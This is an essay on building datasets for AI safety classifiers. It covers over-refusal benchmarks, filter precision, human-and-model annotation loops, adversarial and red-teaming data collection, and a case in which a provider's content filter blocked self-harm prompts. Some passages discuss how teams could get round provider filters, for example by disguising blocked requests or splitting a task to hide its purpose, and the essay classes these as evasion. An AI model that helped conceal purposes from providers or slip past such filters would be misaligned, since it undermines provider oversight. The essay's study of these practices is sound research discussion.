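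The FalseReject pipeline threw away the prompts that every model in its pool answered, so the dataset is difficult by design. Across a fixed group of models, the average refusal rate was 40.5% on FalseReject, 12.1% on XSTest and 6.2% on OR-Bench. The high rate is useful for finding weaknesses, but because of the filtering it doesn't measure how often models refuse ordinary users.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the data. After general training, Llama 3 8B gave useful answers to 57.4% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject's test set. Adding FalseReject examples to the training raised this to 98.8%. The gain was about half as large on the hardest part of OR-Bench, whose prompts came from another pipeline, where the rate rose from 44.6% to 64.7%.

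The judge's mistakes matter most in such a loop, because if it accepts a harmful prompt as harmless, the dataset will teach a model to answer harmful requests. Li and colleagues had a professional reviewer check 200 of their prompts, and 91% were suitable, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The rest were either harmful or too obviously safe to be useful. The paper does not give separate counts for the two, although the harmful ones are much worse. Gemini 3.0 Flash was both generator and judge, so it may have made the same mistakes in both roles.

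Over-refusal data works best alongside harmful examples. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on three sets of 2,400 examples and averaged the results over several benchmarks. With only harmful prompts, the model handled 97.9% of harmful requests safely but answered just 43.5% of harmless ones. With only over-refusal prompts, the figures were 72.6% and 81.9%. The mixed set gave the best balance, at 95.6% and 72.3%. Training on it also produced a better overall score than training on all 262,000 examples of WildJailbreak, so careful selection can compensate for having far fewer examples.

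### How many accepted examples are valid

A filter can be accurate and still leave a dataset with many bad examples. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts and 30% are valid. The filter passes 90% of the valid drafts and 10% of the invalid ones:

- 300 valid drafts × 0.9 = 270 accepted
- 700 invalid drafts × 0.1 = 70 accepted

The filter passes 340 drafts, or 34%, and 270 of those 340 are valid, or about 79%. One in five examples in the finished set is bad. In general, if v is the share of valid drafts, r the share of valid drafts that pass and f the share of invalid drafts that pass, the share of accepted examples that are valid is:

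P = vr / (vr + (1 − v)f)

The quality of the drafts matters as much as the quality of the filter. With the same filter, P is 93% if 60% of the drafts are valid and 50% if 10% are. A team that tests its filter on a balanced set, where half the examples are valid, would measure a P of 90% and greatly overestimate P for a generator that mostly produces diluted text.

A second filter can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, keeping only drafts that pass both leaves 250 examples, 97% of them valid, but discards 57 valid drafts instead of 30. Keeping drafts that pass either filter discards only 3 valid drafts, but the valid share falls to 69%.

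Real filters may share many of their mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared different classifiers' scores on the same jailbreak attempts. The scores of two language-model classifiers correlated more closely with each other than a probe's scores did with those of the better classifier. Combining the probe with the better classifier also worked better than combining the two language-model classifiers. This suggests that the second filter in a data pipeline should work differently from the first, rather than just being another model with similar training.

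### What a filter leaves out

The 30 valid drafts the filter rejected are unlikely to be a random selection, because a filter keeps the kinds of example it recognizes. Suppose 250 of the 300 valid drafts are explicit and 50 only imply the harm. If the filter passes 245 of the explicit drafts and 25 of the subtle ones, it still passes 90% overall. But subtle examples fall from 17% of the valid drafts to 9% of those that pass, so a classifier trained on the result gets few examples of the kind the filter often wrongly rejects.

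The closest evidence comes from Rashid and colleagues, who ran their self-harm queries through three existing guard models. One labeled 56.35% of NodeSyn's queries as safe, compared with 13.69% of the human-written ones. A team using this guard to select harmful queries would have discarded the ones it labeled safe. Rashid and colleagues treat the result as a defect in the guard, which is plausible because the queries were often indirect. But some were also written from the point of view of researchers or health professionals, and a guard could reasonably label a researcher's question as safe.

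An over-refusal loop instead keeps harmless prompts that the guard wrongly flags, so the data covers that guard's false alarms and leaves out those of other models. FalseReject reduces this problem by using a pool of models, since a prompt only has to trigger one of them.

People can catch some of what a filter misses. Padhi and colleagues used an early version of their guard model to score new examples, then sent 1,000 of those with the least certain scores to human labelers. This uses the labelers' time efficiently, but it only finds examples with uncertain scores. Labelers never see a veiled threat that the guard scores as harmless with high confidence.

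Reviewing a random sample of the rejected drafts can also catch confident mistakes. In the example above, the filter rejects 660 drafts, of which 30 are valid, so a reviewer who reads 200 of them would find about nine valid ones. That is enough to notice whether most are the same kind of example, in which case the team can change the filter or write more examples of that kind.

### Organizing a task and concealing it

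In these pipelines, the choice of model or task dealt with most of the refusals, while the stages improved the coverage and quality of the data. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model. Kumar and colleagues chose a model without safety restrictions for their articles after two other supposedly uncensored models refused many of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked for prompts that were meant to be harmless, as did Li and colleagues. These pipelines therefore don't show that dividing the work gets a resistant model to write harmful text.

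Splitting a task into stages can still affect refusals, in two very different ways. In some pipelines, the team states the task's purpose openly and gives each model a smaller, clearer job. Each model is told enough to understand what the finished data will contain and what it is for, and it can refuse at any point. In other pipelines, the team hides the purpose, so a model contributes to something it would probably have refused if it had seen the whole.

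A team can test whether a pipeline depends on concealment, however many stages it has, by asking whether it would still get the data with an accurate description of the dataset at the top of every prompt. If not, the team has to ask whether it can justify the concealment to the model's provider and to other researchers.

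## Human examples expanded by models

People can invent the harmful examples, which is the part of the work that models resist most. They may write a few hundred examples for a model to vary, correct text that a model proposes, or attack a guard model until it makes mistakes. Chu and colleagues found that models seem more willing to reproduce harmful text than to invent it, so a generator should resist less when a person has already written the example.

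The table shows who makes the main decisions in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides the content | Who decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write seeds and a model varies them | Experts choose the kind of harm, and the model writes most of the text | Experts label the seeds, and each variation inherits its seed's label unless someone checks it |
| A model suggests examples and a person accepts, edits or rejects them | The model proposes, and the person has the final say | The person |
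| People attack a target that the team retrains between rounds | The people, guided by what fools the target | The writer, then a second person, with an expert settling disputes |

### Seeds written by experts

Experts can write seeds for cases that a log of real conversations may not contain, and these seeds expose no user's private data. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese safety benchmark, started from an internal policy divided into 269 specific risks. Each risk has one question that asks for the harmful behavior and one statement that asserts it, 538 seeds in total. Reviewers who knew the policy wrote most of the seeds by hand and revised the few that a model had drafted. Each seed stays linked to its risk, so the team can see which parts of the policy the finished set covers.

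*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, from researchers at Apple, describes a longer expansion process. Experts define the risk categories and write examples, focusing particularly on borderline cases. A model then lists variations on each concept, places them in realistic requests, and changes the style and tone. For the experiments, the team also took seed examples from public datasets. They generated a million requests, half of them safe, and trained a small guard model on samples of different sizes. The table shows the guard model's F1 scores.

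| Generated requests | ToxicChat | WildGuard | OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.829 | 0.632 |
| 100,000 | 0.589 | 0.776 | 0.627 |
| 200,000 | 0.581 | 0.813 | 0.650 |
| 500,000 | 0.560 | 0.796 | 0.661 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.554 | 0.855 | 0.647 |

More data did not reliably help. On ToxicChat, which contains real chatbot requests, the first 100,000 generated requests produced all of the improvement, and the next 900,000 reversed part of it. On WildGuard, the guard model did worse with generated data than without it until the set reached a million requests.

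Filtering the generated requests helped more than adding to them. When the team kept only those that closely resembled real ToxicChat examples, F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77, though some of that gain probably came from matching the style of the test set. In a separate experiment, the team generated no requests and only removed suspicious examples from the original training data. This gave an F1 of 0.589 on ToxicChat, the same as with 100,000 generated requests. But on a measure that covers every classification threshold, generation raised the score from 0.44 to 0.67, while cleaning gave 0.43.

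The team also rewarded a generator for writing requests that the guard model got wrong. Mislabeled requests also earned this reward, so the generator soon learned to write unsafe requests when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. After two rounds of this training, the guard model's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.470, compared with 0.686 before the team added any of the generator's text.

None of these experiments replaced the experts' seeds with seeds from a model, so they can't show how much the experts contributed.

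### Suggestions that people accept, edit or reject

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tested Generative Annotation Assistants, models that suggested questions which paid workers could use, edit or ignore. The workers read a passage from Wikipedia, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. In the adversarial settings, they earned a bonus for each valid question that a separate question-answering model got wrong.

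The study compared twenty settings and collected 2,000 checked examples in each. The settings differed in the assistant's training data, whether it also suggested the answer, and how the system picked suggestions. The system picked them by how likely the assistant was to generate them, how badly the question-answering model did on them, or how uncertain that model's answers were.

| Type of collection | Settings | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Best F1 on the hardest test |
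|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no assistant | 1 | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 21.1 |
| Ordinary, suggested questions | 3 | 37.5–63.1 s | 0.62–4.02% | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 1 | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 26.9 |
| Adversarial, suggested questions | 9 | 53.6–72.1 s | 2.25–6.30% | 29.8 |
| Adversarial, suggested questions and answers | 6 | 38.5–57.6 s | 2.90–9.53% | 30.7 |

Suggesting only questions slowed the adversarial workers in six of nine settings, perhaps because the harder suggestions took longer to fix. Suggesting the answer as well made workers faster in all six settings, by up to 37%. The best fooling rate was about five times the rate without an assistant, but nine in ten questions still failed to fool the model.

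The downstream results were more mixed. Models trained on data from the best assisted settings scored up to 6.1 points higher on the two hardest test sets, and up to 1.5 points higher on an ordinary one, than models trained on unassisted adversarial data. But on a collection of other question-answering datasets, used to measure transfer, unassisted adversarial writers produced the best training data of all twenty settings. The setting with the highest fooling rate did not produce the best score on the hardest test. A team that chose its setting by fooling rate could therefore end up with worse training data. This fits Checkervarty's finding that difficult examples are not always the most useful.

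The basic workflow should carry over to safety data, since people can edit a suggested threat as easily as a suggested question, but the benefit may be smaller. The assistant wrote harmless questions, so the task gave no cause for refusals or diluted suggestions. Each answer was also in the passage, so another worker could check it, whereas people often disagree about whether a text is harmful. The largest time savings came from suggesting the answer. The equivalent in safety data would be suggesting the label, which is the decision that most needs independent human judgment.

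A generator can also learn from people's corrections. In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) collected counter-narratives, which are calm, factual replies to hate speech. Twenty experts from two non-governmental organizations supplied 880 pairs of hateful statements and replies. The team trained GPT-2, an early language model, on these pairs and had it write new ones. Three trained reviewers accepted, edited or discarded each new pair, and the team retrained the model on everything accepted so far. Four rounds of this brought the total to 3,000 pairs.

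The share of pairs that reviewers accepted rose from 37% to 61%, and the accepted pairs needed less editing. But the text became more repetitive, and some targeted groups appeared more often at the expense of others. Reviewers also said the pairs they accepted without changes were somewhat stereotyped. A team that tracked only the acceptance rate would have thought the process was steadily improving.

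Fanton and colleagues then ran four more loops in parallel to fix this. They told the model which group to write about, gave it offensive statements from another dataset, trained it on arguments from a debate website, or did all three. Every version reduced repetition and restored the balance between groups to about its original level. Reviewers had to edit more but accepted slightly more pairs. The final dataset has 5,000 pairs.

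### Attacks in rounds

In multi-round adversarial data collection, people try to fool a target model, the team retrains it on their successful and failed attempts, and the people try again. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) used four rounds to build GAHD, a German hate-speech dataset of 10,996 examples. They gave annotators a different kind of support in each round because people working without help tend to run out of ideas.

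In the first round, annotators wrote whatever they liked. In the second, they checked machine translations of English examples that had fooled the target, and could also write new examples based on them. In the third, the team ran a million newspaper sentences through the target and had annotators check the ones it labeled hateful, nearly all of which were false alarms. In the fourth, annotators edited difficult examples from earlier rounds to make hateful texts harmless or the reverse.

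Training the target model on the full dataset raised its macro F1 (the average of the two labels' F1 scores) by 18 to 20 percentage points. The gain was similar on GAHD's test examples and on HateCheck, a separate test suite, so the model had learned more than the habits of GAHD's annotators. Its performance on ordinary web data fell slightly.

To compare the kinds of support fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues also trained the target on equal samples of 800 examples.

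| Source of the 800 examples | Share of hateful examples in the source | Change in accuracy on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, free writing | 46.0% | +2.8 points |
| Round 2, translations | 73.6% | +1.2 points |
| Round 3, newspaper sentences | 1.5% | −2.1 points |
| Round 4, edits that reverse the label | 39.4% | +1.3 points |
| All four rounds mixed | 42.4% | +9.8 points |

The mixture worked best by far. Its 800 examples produced about 80% of the improvement from the full training set, which has 7,701. The balance of labels probably explains part of this. The newspaper sentences made the target miss direct threats more often, and the translations made it flag neutral statements about protected groups more often. But rounds 1 and 4 were fairly balanced too, and neither helped much alone, so variety seems to matter as well. The study can't fully separate the effect of the kind of support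 from the effect of the order of the rounds, because each kind appeared only once.

The rounds also exposed gaps in the definition of hate speech. A second annotator checked each example in the first round and disagreed with the writer on 208 of about 2,200. Most disputes were about which migrants counted as a protected group, quotations that did not show the writer's own view, and threats against unnamed groups. The researchers settled the disputes, clarified the guidelines and corrected the earlier labels. A generator that labels its own output would not have revealed these problems.

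### People and automated attackers on the same targets

Many studies compare automated methods with each other, but few compare people and models directly. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite personal statements to fool the same lie-detecting classifier. Both received the same instructions, up to ten attempts per statement, and the classifier's score after each attempt.

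| Task | Success rate of people | Success rate of Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a true statement look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make a deceptive statement look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |

Using only Llama would yield many lies that the classifier misses but almost no true statements that it wrongly flags. Human writers produced both, but their rewrites often changed the original meaning. After independent raters compared the rewrites with summaries of the originals, the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human cases (24%) and none of the model's. The experiment tested only one model with a simple prompt, so a better attacker might produce both kinds of example.

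Larger comparisons are harder to interpret. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed attacks on 30 security challenges hosted by their company, Dreadnode. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures.) Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted by hand. But users chose their own approach, and those able to automate an attack may be more skilled. The researchers also classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the category partly measures persistence. In over half of the automated cases, users combined automation with manual work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more broadly that attack success rates are often not comparable between methods.

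People also influence automated attacks through the instructions they write. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, adapted five real sets of instructions to different risks and gave them to the same attacking model, which generated 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named a broad risk or a very specific one led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those with explicit definitions of harm led to fewer. The last two findings are tentative because examples and definitions varied only among the five original sets, which differed in many other ways.

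### Blind spots and anchoring

A model that varies seeds usually keeps their basic idea. If the experts never thought of a scam aimed at new immigrants, ten thousand variations on their other scams may not include it. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to widen the range by having GPT-4o rewrite seeds from the viewpoint of invented people, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. This produced more successful attacks than an existing method while keeping the prompts varied, though the gain depended on the persona. A persona can change who is asking and why, but it may not add a kind of harm that the seeds left out.

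A written list of risks makes gaps easier to see, and material from outside the project can help fill them, as it did for Fanton and colleagues. A team can also record where each example came from. *CART* (2026), an automated testing system, labels each test as an exact copy of a seed, an adaptation, an expansion, or a new idea generated without a seed. If nearly all of a target's failures come from copies and adaptations, the team has mostly confirmed what it already knew.

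Suggestions can also anchor annotators, pulling their judgments towards the model's. In a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggested labels made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Models then scored much better against these labels than against labels from unassisted people. A guard model tested this way could look accurate because its own suggestions, or those of a similar model, had shaped the labels used to test it.

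Some safety datasets use procedures that allow anchoring. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a set of 2,123 conversations with AI companions, one annotator labeled every conversation alone and then revised the labels while looking at several models' predictions. The first labels agreed only moderately with the models', so the predictions could have changed many of them. *AgentAuditor* (2025) had models classify records of AI agents' actions first, but experts then reviewed every case and made the final safety decision. They labeled unclear cases "ambiguous," which at least avoids forcing them into the category the model suggested.

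Hiding the suggestion until the person has decided is safer. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a person and a model label every text separately, and another person decides when the two disagree or the model gives inconsistent answers. This still misses mistakes that the person and the model share, so the team should also check a sample of the texts that both labeled the same way.

Anchoring may be less of a problem for content than for labels. Deng and colleagues watched 11 industry practitioners use their tool and found that its suggestions led the practitioners to explore attacks they would not have thought of, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. The study is small, but it supports letting a model suggest ideas while people choose the labels on their own.

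### Tired reviewers and aging examples

Reviewers who read hundreds of similar texts may start accepting whatever looks normal. A second check on only one kind of label won't catch all of their mistakes. In GAHD's third round, annotators marked 87 of 3,227 newspaper sentences as hateful. An expert reviewed only those 87 and disagreed with 40 of the labels, all from one annotator who had misunderstood the definition, not one who was tired. If a tired annotator had missed a hateful sentence, it would have stayed in the dataset labeled as harmless.

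Bartolo and colleagues had three other workers check each question and removed examples from anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time. Pfründer and colleagues included three attention checks and excluded the 11% of participants who failed at least two. Fanton and colleagues limited reviewers to two or three hours a day, with regular breaks.

Examples that people write to fool one target also become less useful as targets improve. In an earlier study, workers fooled an older question-answering model with 8.8% of their questions. Workers without an assistant in Bartolo and colleagues' study fooled a stronger model with 1.86% of theirs, although stricter checking explains some of the difference. Retraining the target between rounds keeps people from repeatedly collecting examples of the same weakness, but the data still reflects one model's mistakes.

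Testing seeds on several systems makes them less likely to depend on one model's quirks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems. Within each of 11 hazard categories, its team kept prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two systems, then ranked them by how many systems responded safely. Two people chose 24 of the top 75 in each category, or 264 seeds in total. The 12 systems will still become outdated, so the team will need to repeat the selection.

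### The burden of harmful text

Expanding human examples lets people write less harmful text, but it can require them to read more of it. At the acceptance rate in Fanton and colleagues' first loop, reviewers read about 1,660 pairs to collect 620. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, concludes that human review is still necessary, especially for subtle and borderline cases.

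Writing attacks can also be distressing in ways that reading them is not. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that content moderators review what others have made, while red-teamers role-play and create disturbing material with the model. In interviews for *AURA* (2024), workers described exhaustion and heightened vigilance in daily life. Those who were better at drawing out harmful answers could feel worse about themselves for it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on the psychological effects of this work and relied largely on studies of content moderators and other people exposed to trauma.

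Fanton and colleagues explained the social purpose of the project to their reviewers, adjusted workloads when necessary and held weekly meetings to catch signs of distress. They do not report whether these measures worked. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support the expertise and well-being of red-teamers instead of replacing them. A team could apply this by having software remove duplicates and obvious failures before anyone reads them.

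The way a team sets up the writing task may also affect how annotators feel and what they write. One worker interviewed for *AURA* found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts, because someone else had thought of them. Deng and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to increase a prompt's harmfulness when they wrote as "I" than when they described a character from outside. Giving annotators suggestions or characters may spare them some guilt and lead them to write severe examples that the dataset would otherwise lack. But a team that relies on prepared prompts gets fewer new ideas from its annotators, and those ideas were the main reason to involve people.

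## Which methods can be defended

An accurate, varied and useful dataset can still be hard to justify. Whether it can be defended depends on whether the generator's provider permits this use, whether the work is lawful, whether the team states its purpose openly, whether other people can check where the data came from, and how much harm the data could do if it leaked. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't settle the others, since a provider may permit something the law forbids, and a lawful dataset may be dangerous to publish.

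Each method tends to be easy to justify in one respect and hard in another.

| Method | Usually easiest to justify | Usually hardest to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | The origin of the examples | The use of people's words without clear consent |
| Base and older models | Openness, because the team has fewer refusals to get around | Permission, if the license limits the use or someone has removed the model's safety training |
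| Pipelines with several stages | Traceability, because the team can record every stage | Openness, if the stages hide the purpose |
| Human examples expanded by models | The origin of the ideas | Permission, because a model still writes most of the harmful text |

### A filter that blocked self-harm prompts

The technology company Billennium faced most of these questions while building *Baszta*, its Polish guard model, which detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Most of the model's training texts were statements, such as hateful posts, but the 520 prompts in its main test set, Gadzi Język, were mostly instructions for an AI system to write or plan something harmful. The team wanted more training examples in that style, so it asked a version of GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure service to write them.

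The team collected 340 prompts about crime and, after removing 12 refusals, 272 about sexual content. When it asked for self-harm prompts, Azure's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. Rather than try to get around the filter, the team used a program to combine verbs, targets, actions and contexts into 200 grammatical Polish prompts that gave no details of self-harm methods.

This choice was defensible. The filter controls what Microsoft's service will write, and the team found a way to write the examples without it. The company also disclosed the block, the numbers and the fallback, so readers can judge the decision.

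### What the synthetic prompts did for the classifier

The 1,294 synthetic prompts in the final training data, including some from an earlier version, made up only 4.9% of it. Yet training one version of the classifier without synthetic data lowered its macro F1 (the average of the five categories' scores) on Gadzi Język from 0.633 to 0.472, the largest effect in ten such experiments. A few examples can change this average a lot, because vulgarity counts for a fifth of it and has only four examples in the test. If the classifier had stopped detecting vulgarity altogether, that would account for 8 of the 16 points lost.

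The results for individual categories are less impressive. The table shows F1 scores for four versions, at thresholds the company chose using the test set.

| Version | What the company added | Crime | Sexual content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nothing | 0.675 | 0.650 | 0.708 |
| 0.2 | A more balanced mix of data, and altered spellings | 0.985 | 0.500 | 0.778 |
| 0.4 | Synthetic crime prompts | 0.985 | 0.621 | 0.800 |
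| 0.5 | Synthetic sexual and self-harm prompts as well | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.750 |

Billennium credits the crime prompts with raising the crime score from 0.675 to 0.985, but version 0.2 had already reached 0.985 without them. A classifier that flagged every prompt would also score 0.985, because 505 of the 520 test prompts are about crime.

The self-harm scores don't establish whether the template prompts helped. The score fell from 0.800 to 0.750 when the team added the template prompts together with the sexual ones, but the test has only 31 self-harm prompts, so a few errors could account for the drop. The final version scored 0.820, but by then the company had also changed how it trained the model.

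A different test gives better evidence that prompts written as orders were useful. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained Bielik Guard, a rival Polish classifier, on 6,885 texts labeled by volunteers. Billennium compared its own classifier with Bielik Guard on 1,725 translated prompts, 810 of which framed the request as role-play or fiction. F1 was lower on those 810 than on the plain prompts, by 1.9 points for Billennium's classifier and 8.7 points for Bielik Guard. The confidence interval for the difference between the two drops just includes zero, and the classifiers differ in other ways, so this is only a promising sign.

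Billennium did not measure how natural the templates were, but some loss of naturalness seems likely. Five verbs, five targets, four actions and two contexts would be enough for 200 combinations, so the same few phrases might recur throughout the synthetic data. Every synthetic prompt is also an order, while a person in distress might describe a feeling or ask an indirect question. Any artificial pattern would matter most for self-harm, where synthetic prompts made up about 41% of the positive training examples, compared with 11% for sexual content and 7% for crime.

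Synthetic data may be useful for training and evaluation even if it can be distinguished from real data, as Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, a report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. To find out how much the templates hurt the classifier's performance, Billennium would have to train it with and without them and test both versions on real messages about self-harm.

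### When a workaround becomes an evasion

Billennium respected the block, and the case for doing so is strong. A provider usually can't verify who is asking, and attackers also claim to be researchers. A team that overrides a block because its intentions are good relies on a judgment nobody else can check.

But filters and models make mistakes, as the high refusal rates for harmless protein questions showed, so a block doesn't reliably show that a request is wrong. Azure's filter was inconsistent in this project. It stopped nearly all the self-harm requests, yet 171 of the sexual prompts also carry a crime label because they concern child sexual abuse material or trafficking. According to the company's main account, GPT-5 wrote them. A team should therefore stop when a filter blocks it, but it can't assume that everything the filter allows is acceptable.

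A block also applies to a service, not to a whole subject. If it prohibited the whole subject, Billennium's templates would have violated it too, and nobody could build a classifier that recognizes requests about self-harm.

Others think models are wrong to refuse safety work and that providers should fix this by giving trusted teams more access. Their best argument is that providers do this work themselves. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* include internal and external red-teaming for misuse such as fraud and inciting violence. If the work is legitimate when Anthropic arranges it, providers only have to decide who else can be trusted to do it. With access, a team could also get more natural text than templates produce.

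The weakness of this position is that the provider decides who gets access, even when applicants may want to criticize its models. A small team may wait months for an answer or never qualify. Access is still worth requesting, because an approved exception is much easier to defend than one a team makes on its own. Billennium mentions no request to Microsoft for a different filter setting.

A team can also switch to a less restricted model, on the argument that one company's refusals are a feature of its product and don't bind everyone else. A developer who publishes a base model has chosen to let people run it without the safeguards of a chat service. Billennium could have run such a model on its own computers, which might have produced more varied self-harm prompts.

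Using a model that complies can be defended only if the license permits the use and the team replaces the missing safeguards with limits on what the model may write, secure storage and human review. If someone has altered the model to stop it refusing, the team also has to check whether the original license allowed the alteration.

In practice, these positions lead to the same conclusion in many cases. Writing templates, applying for access and moving to a suitably licensed model all leave the first provider's decision in place. Disguising a blocked request until the filter misses it, or inventing a purpose, overrides that decision without the provider's knowledge, which is evasion even when the team intends to build a safety classifier. Splitting a task to hide its purpose is also evasion, and a pipeline makes this easy to do.

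Rephrasing a request is harder to classify. An accurate explanation of the project gives the model better information, and a provider should have no reason to object to it. The provider might well object to fifty rewordings that differ only in how well they get past a filter. A practical check is whether the team would be comfortable sending the provider its complete logs.

### Provider terms and access programs

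A model may refuse work that its provider's terms allow or do work that they forbid. Switching to another of the provider's models therefore reduces refusals without necessarily changing what the team is allowed to do.

Training a classifier on a model's outputs may also require the provider's permission. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, summarizes Anthropic's usage policy as forbidding customers to train other AI models on its models' outputs without prior authorization. On that reading, a team would need permission to train a guard model on text from Claude even if all the text were harmless. The summary may simplify the clause, and it gives an effective date of November 12, 2026, so a team should check the terms that apply on the day it generates the data.

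Those terms can change during a project. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) announced changes that took effect on September 15, 2025, including some on cybersecurity and AI agents. A team that keeps a dated copy of the terms can later show which rules it worked under.

The exceptions are narrow. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* refers to a verification program with its own eligibility criteria. It also allows the company to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, to suit their public mission and legal powers. Neither these arrangements nor OpenAI's Daybreak program is an obvious route for a university group that needs examples of self-harm.

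A team that breaks the terms, or seems to, may lose its account. Anthropic reports 398,000 appeals against bans and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026, a ratio of about 11%. Some bans are therefore wrong, and most appeals fail. The figures cover all users, so they don't measure how often the company bans legitimate researchers.

A proposed safe harbor would reduce this risk. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided the researchers followed agreed rules, such as reporting what they found. This would help people who look for jailbreaks in a company's model, but it might not cover a team that uses the model to write ten thousand examples for an unrelated classifier, because that team isn't testing the company's product. A company also can't promise protection from criminal law.

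### What the EU AI Act requires and permits

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to carry out and document adversarial testing. This supports the view that such testing is legitimate and necessary. But the duty falls on the provider and gives outside researchers no right to use a model for testing or to have its filters removed.

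The act also exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service (Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the act). A guard model still under development would probably qualify. It is less clear that the exemption covers the use of a commercial generator, which is already on the market. Other EU laws, including data protection law, still apply to the research.

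Billennium cites neither provision to defend its synthetic data. It says that building a safety classifier from such data, with documented governance, is consistent with Article 10(5) of the act. This reading has several problems.

Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and moved the rule to a new Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, five weeks before the date on Billennium's report.

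The new article doesn't support the claim either. Invented prompts that describe no real person contain no personal data, so they don't need this permission. The article also applies only where other data won't work, which means synthetic data should be tried first, but it doesn't cover whether a particular set of harmful prompts is acceptable. It also concerns detecting bias, which is a different task from detecting requests for help with a crime.

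The synthetic prompts may still be lawful, but not because of Article 10(5). The real texts in the training data raise more serious data protection questions because they include translated posts about self-harm, which could reveal facts about someone's health. Article 4a might permit some work on bias with such posts, but the team would need another legal basis for ordinary classifier training.

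### Material that is off limits

Generating sexual material involving children is unacceptable, even for a safety purpose. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) reproduces a clause that forbids sexualizing minors even in fiction or role-play. The policy also commits Anthropic to reporting any child sexual abuse material it detects, including AI-generated material.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that receives them, in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known abuse material and so needs no newly generated examples. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown material, so a researcher who generated such material could be reported to the authorities.

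Two kinds of generation will be prohibited AI practices under EU law from December 2, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bans cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. They apply to anyone who uses an AI system to make such material, and to companies that offer systems designed for it or lacking reasonable safeguards.

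The introductory text of the European Union's regulation says that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to assess whether a system complies with the ban, where national law provides a defense. This covers tests of whether a generator can produce the material, but gives no general permission to build a training set from the results. A team would need legal advice before attempting even the test. For intimate images of real adults, the exception is consent, so someone building a detector would need the explicit agreement of everyone depicted.

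Billennium's 171 prompts are close to this line. The company describes them as short and non-graphic, and says it produced no real illegal material. A request for abuse material is different from the material itself, and a guard model has to recognize such requests. But of all the examples in the dataset, these most need an independent check, and outsiders can't see them. Minimal templates written by people with legal advice would be easier to defend here than generated text, which might include details nobody asked for.

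### Full, gated or code-only release

Once a team has made a dataset, it has to decide who may see it.

| Release | What others can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | Every example and label | Anyone can misuse the data or train on its test examples |
| Gated data | The same, after the owner approves them | The owner may refuse critics, and approved users may leak copies |
| Code without outputs | The procedure | A rerun may produce different text, or the provider may block it |

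Johansson and colleagues recommend sharing synthetic data only with trusted parties who have a legitimate need for it. They argue that online safety datasets can be riskier than others because so much of their content may be harmful, and that someone could use it to produce and spread more harmful content.

How much of the data to publish depends on what it contains. An attacker learns little from a list of short requests without answers. Answers that contain working instructions are dangerous in themselves, as are prompts that still work against current models. A team could publish the harmless examples and a reviewed sample of the harmful ones, then restrict access to the rest.

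Withholding data hinders research, as the Polish case shows. Because Bielik Guard is an open model, Billennium could run it on the same test prompts as its own classifier. At first, Billennium's classifier appeared to lead on macro F1, 0.699 to 0.619. But the company had tuned its own classifier's thresholds and left Bielik Guard's at their default. When it tuned both, Bielik Guard scored 0.782 and Billennium's classifier scored 0.712, a difference too uncertain to establish a winner. Billennium withdrew its claim to a lead on that measure.

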